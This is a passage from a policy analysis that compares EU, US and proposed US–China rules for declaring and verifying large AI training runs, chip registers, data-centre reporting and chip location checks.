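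The summary is mainly for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, and it is too general to verify a ban on particular content. The largest size category for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. A broad description of scientific data could cover a small but dangerous set of biological sequences without mentioning them, and the domain list could omit the website they came from. To verify a ban, the AI Office would have to ask for the more detailed documentation and then find a way to confirm that the company had trained on the data it described.

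#### When a modified model needs a new declaration

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover the modification, including the new training data.

For an original model of 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 3.3×10^25 FLOP, which the example site could perform in just under ten days. A company could therefore take a model of that size with public weights, train it on 100,000 H100s for nine days and have no duty under this guideline to document the result. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation went into the original and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the site would reach in about 23 hours.

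A threshold of one third of the original compute is convenient for deciding who does the paperwork, but it doesn't reliably show how much a model has changed. A short period of fine-tuning can remove safety training or add a specialized skill. The threshold also allows gaps in the model's history. If three unrelated companies modified a model one after another, each using 3×10^25 FLOP, the total compute would almost double, though no company would have used more than a third of the original. An agreement about model lineage would need records of smaller changes, even if it required full documentation only for large ones.

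### What Europe requires about a data center

The EU collects information about buildings under a separate law on energy efficiency. Owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report by 15 May each year. The rules date from 2023 and 2024, and the first reports to the European database were due in September 2024.

An operator reports the data center's location, owner, floor area, installed IT power, total electricity use and the share used by computing equipment. The report also covers water, waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

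The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold is far below any in the American proposal. At 1.27 kilowatts of IT power per H100, a site with about 390 chips would reach it. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, which could be mistaken for an ordinary industrial load, would have roughly 6.4 megawatts of IT power. It would have to report in the EU, but it was only one-twentieth of the minimum size in BIS's definition.

The database doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. Its measure of server capacity uses a benchmark designed for general-purpose processors, which is a poor measure of the work an AI chip can do. The example site's entry would show 127 megawatts of installed IT power and, if the site ran at full load all year, about 1.1 terawatt-hours of electricity for computing. An official could infer from the site's size that it probably did AI work, but not which chips it used.

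An inspector also cannot identify individual training runs from annual totals. A 29-day training run would account for about 8% of the example site's yearly electricity use, and the total would be almost the same if the chips had run inference instead. The inspector would need readings at least every few minutes to tell training from inference.

### The example site under both systems

Suppose that the site's owner planned a run of 10^26 FLOP and a little more, enough to exceed the American threshold. In Texas, under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have heard about it. In France, with a model meant for the European market, the owner would have to deal with both the AI Office and the energy authorities:

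| Item | US proposal, never in force | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Site location | Required by Biden's order, but not among the guaranteed questions | In the energy database |
| Chips in the cluster | Only if the cluster passed 10^20 operations a second and BIS asked | No direct question, but hardware-days give an estimate |
| Network | Links above 300 gigabits a second helped to define a cluster | No plan of the links between chips |
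| Planned run | Up to six months ahead, above 10^26 operations | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Dataset | Not among the guaranteed questions | Public summary, with more detail for the AI Office |
| Earlier models | Not among the guaranteed questions | Named in the documentation |
| Electricity | Not among the guaranteed questions | Yearly total for the site, and an estimate for the run |
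| Who could check | BIS, with a legal power to inspect premises | The AI Office for the model, national authorities for energy |

The European entries would be more useful if an official could compare the energy reported for a model with the electricity used by the data center where the provider trained it. This is difficult because the provider and the data center operator are often different companies, the two reports go to different officials, and the model form doesn't ask for the site's address. An agreement could fix this easily by requiring the report on each training run and the report on its data center to give the same cluster number.

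Neither the US nor the EU rules require a chip register with identifiers, so an official would have no way to notice if an owner moved 10,000 chips to another building and replaced them with older ones. The rules also don't require an account of what a cluster does between declared runs, so an undeclared job on a declared cluster could go unnoticed.

The European rules also leave gaps that matter more to a rival state than to a consumer. The AI Act exempts models used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the energy rules exempt data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. A model that a company uses only internally may also fall outside the act, even if the company uses it to develop its next model. The American proposal handled internal models better, because the training run triggered the report whether or not the company released the model.

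## A draft US–China agreement with a chip register and approval of training runs

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for declaring AI projects, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under their draft, a rival government would see the declarations as well as a regulator. The United States and China would lead a coalition that registers all but the smallest groups of AI chips in its member states. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing, and larger runs would be illegal. No government has adopted the draft, and the authors acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

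### The aim and the scheme

The draft is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. The draft therefore sets its limits low and also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

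A government that rejected this aim could still use the scheme. The chip register and run reports would work in much the same way if the training ceiling were a thousand times higher, or if states wanted only advance warning, as in Daley's proposal. The low limits mainly create more work, because they subject university clusters and fairly ordinary models, as well as the largest data centers, to inspection.

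An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register, receive the run reports and coordinate inspections. It would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, so the draft has no independent body that reports only whether a site complied. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis.

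### Registering the chips

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. Two neighboring halls would count as one cluster even with no cable between them, which they would not under the American proposal of 2024.

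Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. A university or small company might have to move its chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would also have to limit the number of facilities so that inspectors could cover them all.

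Each state would submit its register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. For each cluster, the register would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and how the chips are connected. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own territory, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. The START parties, by contrast, usually reported changes after making them.

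Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise write off working chips as scrap and hide them. If 5% of the 100,000 H100s at the example site failed each year, inspectors would have to account for about 14 broken chips a day.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would need to train a model. They assume 8-bit numbers, which give an H100 a peak of about 1.98×10^15 operations a second, and 50% utilization:

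*16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10^16 operations a second*

At this speed, the cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, in 7.3 days. It would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the draft bans training. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the times would be 18 days and five years. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would have to train for years to break the ban. A two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

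Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists could spend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would affect more people who pose no threat and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be reliably monitored. The draft therefore requires states to register some clusters that MIRI doubts anyone could reliably find.

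Although Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to register everything, an appendix sets out a more gradual schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The training times in this table use the authors' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Registration due | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
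| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7 days | 2 years |

If states kept to this schedule, they would register most clusters before an owner could finish a prohibited run begun on the first day. The largest clusters are the exception, and under the appendix officials would go to the major data centers on day 1, partly to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Article V's single 120-day deadline is much looser for large sites, since the example site could perform about 4×10^26 FLOP in that time. The appendix is looser for small clusters, but a state that took the two years it allows to register them would be in breach of Article V after 120 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering in stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

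### Approving a training run

Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no report. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run began. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU requires notification. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train.

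Inspectors from the Technical Body would examine the code and data at the training facility or through a secure system. The state would supervise and log their access to the data, and they could not take data or storage devices away. If the inspectors could not see enough of the data, the Technical Body could refuse to approve the run.

An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so a run just above 10^22 would cost roughly $10,000. An American university spending that much on a model would need the Chinese inspector's approval. The draft sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so either government could hold up the other's research during an unrelated dispute.

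The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. The draft restricts research into better training methods, so an unlisted method could be evidence of a violation. Comparing code with a list is also easier than predicting a model's capabilities, although inspectors would still have to decide when a variation on a listed method had become a new one.

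Developers often adjust a run while it is under way. The Technical Body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers would report any they made. The state would also have to hand over checkpoints on request, including the finished model. If the Technical Body found worrying capabilities or behavior, it could order a pause.

The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, and some of these runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP. People could also keep using models trained before the agreement, because the parameters of many are public and no inspector could recall every copy. They could train these models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP. The European guideline on modified models sets a limit more than 300 times higher for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

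### Seven hours at the example site

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the example site would pass the approval threshold in about four minutes and the ban soon afterward:

*10^24 FLOP ÷ 4×10^19 operations a second ≈ 25,000 seconds ≈ 7 hours*

In the 90 days between two register updates, the site could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP, or 300 times the limit for a single run. The register would look the same at the end, so only continuous checks could show what the chips had done.

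Those checks would have to be very thorough. About 325 of the site's 100,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the site's computation, the remaining 1% would be enough for three runs at the limit. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and the site could perform 1.7×10^25 FLOP in that time. Scher and colleagues say the deadline may need to be shorter.

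Article VII of the draft therefore requires continuous verification on site. The operator would declare what it was using the chips for, and the Technical Body could have some of the declared work rerun to see whether the results matched. It could also use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Another option is to slow the links between chips to hinder large training runs.

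If these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but poor verification methods could leave billions of dollars of equipment idle even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues consider the security features in current chips too weak for remote monitoring, and think such features may need two to five more years of development before they could withstand a state that cheats in secret.

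Foreign inspectors could visit military and intelligence data centers less often and rely more on automated checks. The authors worry that this unequal treatment might seem unfair. A more serious problem is that these sites are the obvious place for a state to hide a prohibited run, where 325 chips would be easy to overlook.

### Cost and secrecy

Scher and colleagues concede that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse and that people could keep using existing models. They also reject the less disruptive option of waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Readers who think the risk is lower than Scher and colleagues do will find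 these replies less convincing.

Any version of the scheme would put secrets at risk, because AI companies would have to show their code and training data to officials from a rival country. Supervision and the ban on removing storage devices would make copying harder, but an inspector who understood a clever piece of code could still remember it. The whitelist would reduce the loss somewhat, since the code could contain only methods already on the list, but it would not protect the data.

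The register would also give both governments an up-to-date list of each other's AI sites, and Article XII would allow attacks on some of them. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could use cyberattacks or military strikes, normally after trying measures such as sanctions. The authors argue that states would do this anyway and that written rules would help prevent abuse. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly, and the Executive Council would review it. But the Council works by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

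The consensus rule also weakens the search for undeclared sites. Any member could request a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. That approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The authors expect both governments to keep using their own intelligence services, which might find a suspicious building but couldn't send inspectors into it. A revised draft could deny the suspected state a vote.

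### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

A fixed FLOP limit becomes less strict as training methods improve, because developers need less computation to produce a model of the same ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year. Three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the improvement at roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the smallest amount of computation that sufficed for each level of ability and includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run.

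The difference matters a great deal for the draft. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^24 FLOP after about four years. At 16-fold it would take 20 months, and at 60-fold just over a year. The MIRI analysis is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold for the following year.

The authors' two main replies are that the restrictions on research should slow this progress and that the thresholds can change. Secret research would still be hard to detect if it involved only a few people and ordinary computers. The Technical Body could test newly approved models to see how much ability a given amount of computation now produced, and its director could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The lower threshold would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it.

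Revising the training limits wouldn't address models that already exist. The draft mainly controls training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then. If today's models could do important AI research, inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether the chips were training or running them. The authors expect this to be much harder.

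Lowering the limits also makes small clusters more important. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including this one. They asked how well inspectors could control declared chips, track new ones and find hidden ones as the computation needed for a violation fell. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so political obstacles could cause the other two tasks to fail sooner.

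An owner could also spread a training run across many clusters that were each too small to register. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who found one such cluster might not be able to show that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of such networks and identifies a gap in the original definition of a cluster that must be registered, which counted computing speed but not memory. An older Nvidia A100 has about a third of an H100's speed but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Under that definition, an owner could have kept 50 A100s together without registering them.

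MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, which would reduce the 50 A100s to 16. It estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. That would mean tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could become a whistleblower.

This defense is weaker against smaller violations. On the draft's own assumptions, 100 clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if slow connections caused no loss of speed. Real connections would slow the run, but setting up a few hundred sites would take far fewer people than setting up tens of thousands. The draft's ban starts so far below the frontier that a violator could break it with a much smaller operation than the one MIRI considers too big to hide.

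### Leaving the agreement, and getting there

If a state openly broke the agreement, other states would have little time to react, even with perfect checks. A member withdrawing from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. A government that expelled the inspectors instead could reach 10^24 FLOP at the example site the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen this warning time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because of their benefits, and rely on other states being willing to intervene quickly. Countries that never joined could also keep developing AI. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter such projects.

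The authors don't expect governments to adopt the whole scheme at once. They suggest that the United States and China could first promise to avoid certain uses of AI, track chips within their own borders and declare a limited amount of the data. The two countries would next confidentially exchange yearly lists of their most important AI systems, with each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of their data centers. They would also notify each other before major training runs. They would test ways of verifying chip use and negotiate binding limits only after these steps.

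A government could take these early steps without accepting the paper's case for a halt. The advance notices would be more useful than the yearly lists, since the example site could perform about 1.2×10^27 FLOP between lists. But the notices would start before any agreed inspections, so each government would have to use its own intelligence to judge whether the other had left out a run.

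## Checking a chip register against production, sales and location

A list of declared chips can't show which chips its owner left out. Inspectors can look for omissions by starting with the factories that made the chips and tracing where each one went. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on this method. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Neither trusts the other, so each insists on knowing where almost all of the other's AI chips are. The group recommends the scenario but does not forecast it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

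### From the factory to an audited site

The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find all existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, calls these data centers "whitesites".

New chips are easier to check because so few companies make them. The United Nations brief on verification estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Auditors at TSMC's factories and a handful of others could record the chips produced and check that each shipment went to a licensed customer.

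Under the scheme described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories, buyers and data centers would all register and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that trained AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Each chip would therefore appear in the records of its maker, its buyer and its site, so an owner who wanted to hide one would have to get all three sets of records changed.

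Nobody audited existing chips when they left the factory. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. These records are probably best for the first sale. A chip may then pass from a server manufacturer to a reseller to a cloud company, and any of them may have kept poor records or lied.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports this figure but leaves the calculation to a supplement on covert projects, so the estimate is hard to judge from the article alone. Kokotajlo says in the interview that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centers that owners could declare. His figure describes where the chips are, not how many of the remaining chips an investigator would find.

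Outsiders can estimate past chip sales from public information. Epoch AI works out how many chips each vendor has sold from company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports, then assigns them to owners using company disclosures and reports of large purchases. It warns that the results are no substitute for proprietary industry research. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also lists a database of chip imports, updated in November 2026, that draws on customs and domestic production data. Inspectors with access to the invoices could do much better. The public figures would still be a useful check on those invoices, because companies reported their earnings to shareholders, and their shipments to customs, before a chip register could give them a reason to misreport.

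### The nuclear inventory and a balance for chips

Nuclear inspectors already combine an itemized list with a calculation of what should be on it. The operator counts and measures all the nuclear material in a plant and sends the IAEA a physical inventory listing. The listing gives each item's material type, quantity, exact location, form (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any change since the last report. The IAEA then compares the listing with its own measurements and with the plant's material balance.

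Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, both for computing hardware and for model development. She assessed how technically complex each tool would be, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Her equivalent of the inventory listing is a hardware inventory report, which an AI developer or data center operator would submit confidentially to a central authority. It would list all the hardware at a site, including chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

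Krawec rates the present feasibility of this report as low because no authority can compel companies to submit one. She gives a high rating to a public database of news, patents, company announcements and hardware shipments, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Large operators presumably keep an inventory for their own purposes, so her low rating doesn't mean that companies couldn't produce one. Two governments could also do without a central authority by exchanging inventories directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles, if they could agree to.

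For a country that makes chips, the balance is:

*unexplained = made − exported − certified destroyed − declared*

If the country also imports chips, inspectors add the imports to the number made. The example below is for a country that has made a million chips of one type:

| Entry | Chips | Main evidence | How an owner could hide chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 | Factory records | Report too few |
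| Exported | 200,000 | Customs records in both countries | Invent a foreign buyer |
| Certified destroyed | 30,000 | Inspectors' certificates | Put fakes in the scrap |
| Declared | 755,000 | The chip register and site visits | List chips that are elsewhere |
| Unexplained | 15,000 | The calculation | |

The gap is 1.5% of production and could reflect a secret cluster or bad bookkeeping. If the factory's figure for good chips is uncertain by 2%, the balance is uncertain by 20,000 chips, which is more than the gap. Inspectors face the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant.

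Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. Inspectors could compare the factory's list with the register to find the serial number and last known buyer of each of the 15,000 missing chips, then question those buyers. Comparing totals can also miss a violation if one error cancels another, for example if a company loses 5,000 chips and accidentally lists 5,000 others twice. Matching serial numbers would expose both errors.

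The balance can't reveal a secret factory, because the factory's chips would be missing from both the production count and the register. It also covers only physical chips. A company that rents computing capacity abroad would own no chips for its country to declare, so the register would have to record users as well as owners.

### What a 1.5% gap would contain

The size of the gap depends on what the 1.5% is a percentage of. Astral Codex Ten describes the 98.5% as a share of all existing chips, but later as the share of China's chips that the United States could be sure were in audited sites. These quantities could be very different.

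Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the same group, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2027, with the total growing 2.25-fold a year. That implies about 44 million in December 2026. The projection is old, so the true number could easily be millions higher or lower.

On that figure, 1.5% of the world's stock is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, six to seven times as many as at the example site. If they were all in one cluster running at 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in four and a half days. They probably wouldn't be, since some would be broken, some would be in small groups in several countries, and a site that held them all would be one of the largest in the world.

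China's share is much smaller. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of those would be 30,000. A cluster of that size would take about 14 weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is slow but practical for a government.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how hard it is to account for chips after they are sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still sent large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

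An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, covered 2024 alone and ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. It drew partly on online advertisements for restricted chips, whose sellers may have exaggerated their stock. Ranges this wide suggest that outsiders know roughly how serious the problem is, but not precisely enough to close a chip balance.

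The projection of 44 million chips for 2026 gives about 20 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be 3.3% of that stock, more than double the gap that Plan A allows, and even the low end of its range would be about 1.5%. Investigators could therefore reach 98.5% only if they found most of the smuggled chips.

Registering smuggled chips may be less difficult than it sounds, because chips hidden from American customs officers aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Many of them probably run in ordinary commercial data centers, and the Chinese government could order their owners to declare them. The owners would be reluctant to comply if the US government used the register to prosecute their suppliers, so a chip agreement would probably need an amnesty.

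Legal sales can leave gaps too. The United States has started to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the previous limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of their customers' customers, and send chips to an independent laboratory for testing. The laboratory test is easy to check, but a certificate about security at a Chinese data center is much weaker evidence unless someone can visit.

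### Chips that China makes itself

Customs records can't be used to track chips that never cross a border. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by the end of 2025, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei's manufacturing partner does most of its production in China, so American investigators would need access to Chinese factories.

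They would start with silicon wafers, the discs on which a factory prints many chips at once:

*working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield*

Yield is the fraction of chips that work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 of these. If each wafer holds 80 large chips, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 640,000 working chips at a yield of 40% and 800,000 at 50%. A factory that achieved 50% and reported 40% could therefore hide 160,000 chips a month, even if inspectors had counted every wafer correctly. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the test results for individual chips and watch the factory destroy those that failed.

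The wafer count also misses parts made before an agreement began. A company could stockpile unpackaged chips and memory and assemble them years later, and auditors who arrived at the factory after the agreement began would not have seen the parts being made. An opening declaration would have to include unfinished chips and high-speed memory as well as finished processors.

Counting chips in different units can create a false gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025. That is more than twice the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply, partly because many Chinese chips are much slower than an H100. Inspectors should balance each type of chip separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end.

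### Why Plan A tolerates missing chips

Whether a 1.5% gap is acceptable depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that a single cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents could exceed in about an hour. Plan A lets declared projects keep growing and relies on them to stay well ahead of anything hidden.

If owners declared every new chip and the world's stock kept growing 2.25-fold a year, a fixed number of hidden chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to 0.3% in two years. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

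Better algorithms could overturn that calculation. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers may well discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A makes this more worrying in one respect, because it requires companies to publish research that a covert project could read. The AI Futures Project replies that companies will invest less in discoveries they have to give away, so progress will come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, has reportedly accepted that it will be mostly up to regulators to slow algorithmic research. The safety of the chip gap therefore depends on controlling that research, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

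Another critic would rather destroy many of the chips and the factories that make them. Kokotajlo argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of declared ones, but might give a large one if everyone else had given theirs up. The critic thought spies would probably expose such a project, and that most chips fail after about five years. If 5% of the hidden chips failed each year, as in the earlier illustration for the example site, 60% would still work after a decade. If most failed within five years, a project without new supplies would be almost over by then. Declared sites could help settle how long chips last by reporting how many of theirs fail each year.

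The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's chips but not how they would settle disputes about using them. Each government could disable the other's computing capacity but would lose its own by doing so, and the essay doubts that either would accept this without agreed procedures for lesser disputes. Kokotajlo answered that openness would be an improvement even if governments had to bargain over each case, and invited better proposals. If a chip register's balance showed 15,000 missing chips, the two sides would need to have agreed on who investigates, how long the owner has to find them, and what happens if they don't turn up.

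The essay also doubts that China would want the deal, since China may not expect to fall far behind. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but thought it would strengthen America's. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a related complaint from the researcher Richard Ngo, who finds it hard to tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are meant to be realistic. The 98.5% figure would be much more useful to negotiators with a range and a list of what could make it wrong.

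Many readers objected that keeping track of chips would amount to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but leave most people alone. Ordinary computers could stay off the register because training one frontier model on them would take, by Plan A's estimate, 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. This reply addresses worries about registration well, but not the essay's stronger objection, which concerns the monitoring equipment inside the data centers. If most of the economy came to depend on AI, a government that could read data center traffic could read almost everything. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if far more of the traffic were exempt from storage.

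### Checking where a declared chip is

A complete register may still give the wrong address for a chip. The most direct check is to visit the site. An inspector can open a random sample of servers rather than examine all 100,000 H100s at the example site, which would fill 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If the owner had replaced the chips in 2% of the servers with dummies, a sample of 150 servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the altered servers. If the owner had replaced the chips in only 0.5%, the inspector would need to open about 600 servers for the same chance.

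Inspectors need to check more than the serial number on the outside of a server. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information, a news site, into smugglers who had already sent their servers to China when they learned of an upcoming inspection. They copied the servers' serial numbers and attached the copies to other machines. Inspectors could counter this by reading an identifier electronically from each chip, preferably one protected by a secret key that the owner can't extract. A register that covered both countries would also help, because the same serial numbers would eventually appear at a second address.

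Inspectors can't be at every site all the time, so several proposals would have chips prove their location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, and light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

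*maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

A reply that arrives after one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometers of the trusted server. The owner can slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone has extracted the key and put it in a machine near the server. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. The server also has to be near the declared site. If it is 500 kilometers away, the method can't narrow the chip's position to less than 500 kilometers.

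Nvidia has developed software that uses such delays to locate its chips. As of November 2026, its reported accuracy was about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia hasn't gone to Shanghai. It is less useful near a border. Much of Singapore, for example, lies within 20 miles of Johor Bahru in Malaysia.

The method would also need changes before two rivals could rely on it. China would be unlikely to accept measurements from servers that an American company controlled, and Huawei's chips would need an equivalent that the US government trusted. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so inspectors would have to treat long silences as a reason to visit. Even with these problems solved, the method would only place a chip within a 20-mile radius, an area of more than 1,200 square miles. An owner could move chips from a declared hall to a secret one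 across town without failing the test, and inspectors would find out only by opening the servers the chips were supposed to be in.

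## Checking a declared data center from satellite images, permits and construction visits

An owner can move a rack of chips across town in an afternoon, but the building, power supply and cooling for a large cluster take months to install, and much of the work is visible to satellites. This lets Epoch AI track large AI data centers without their owners' help. In late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. One of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. The site is a good test of the method because xAI has made public claims that outsiders could compare with the images.

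### From fans to chips

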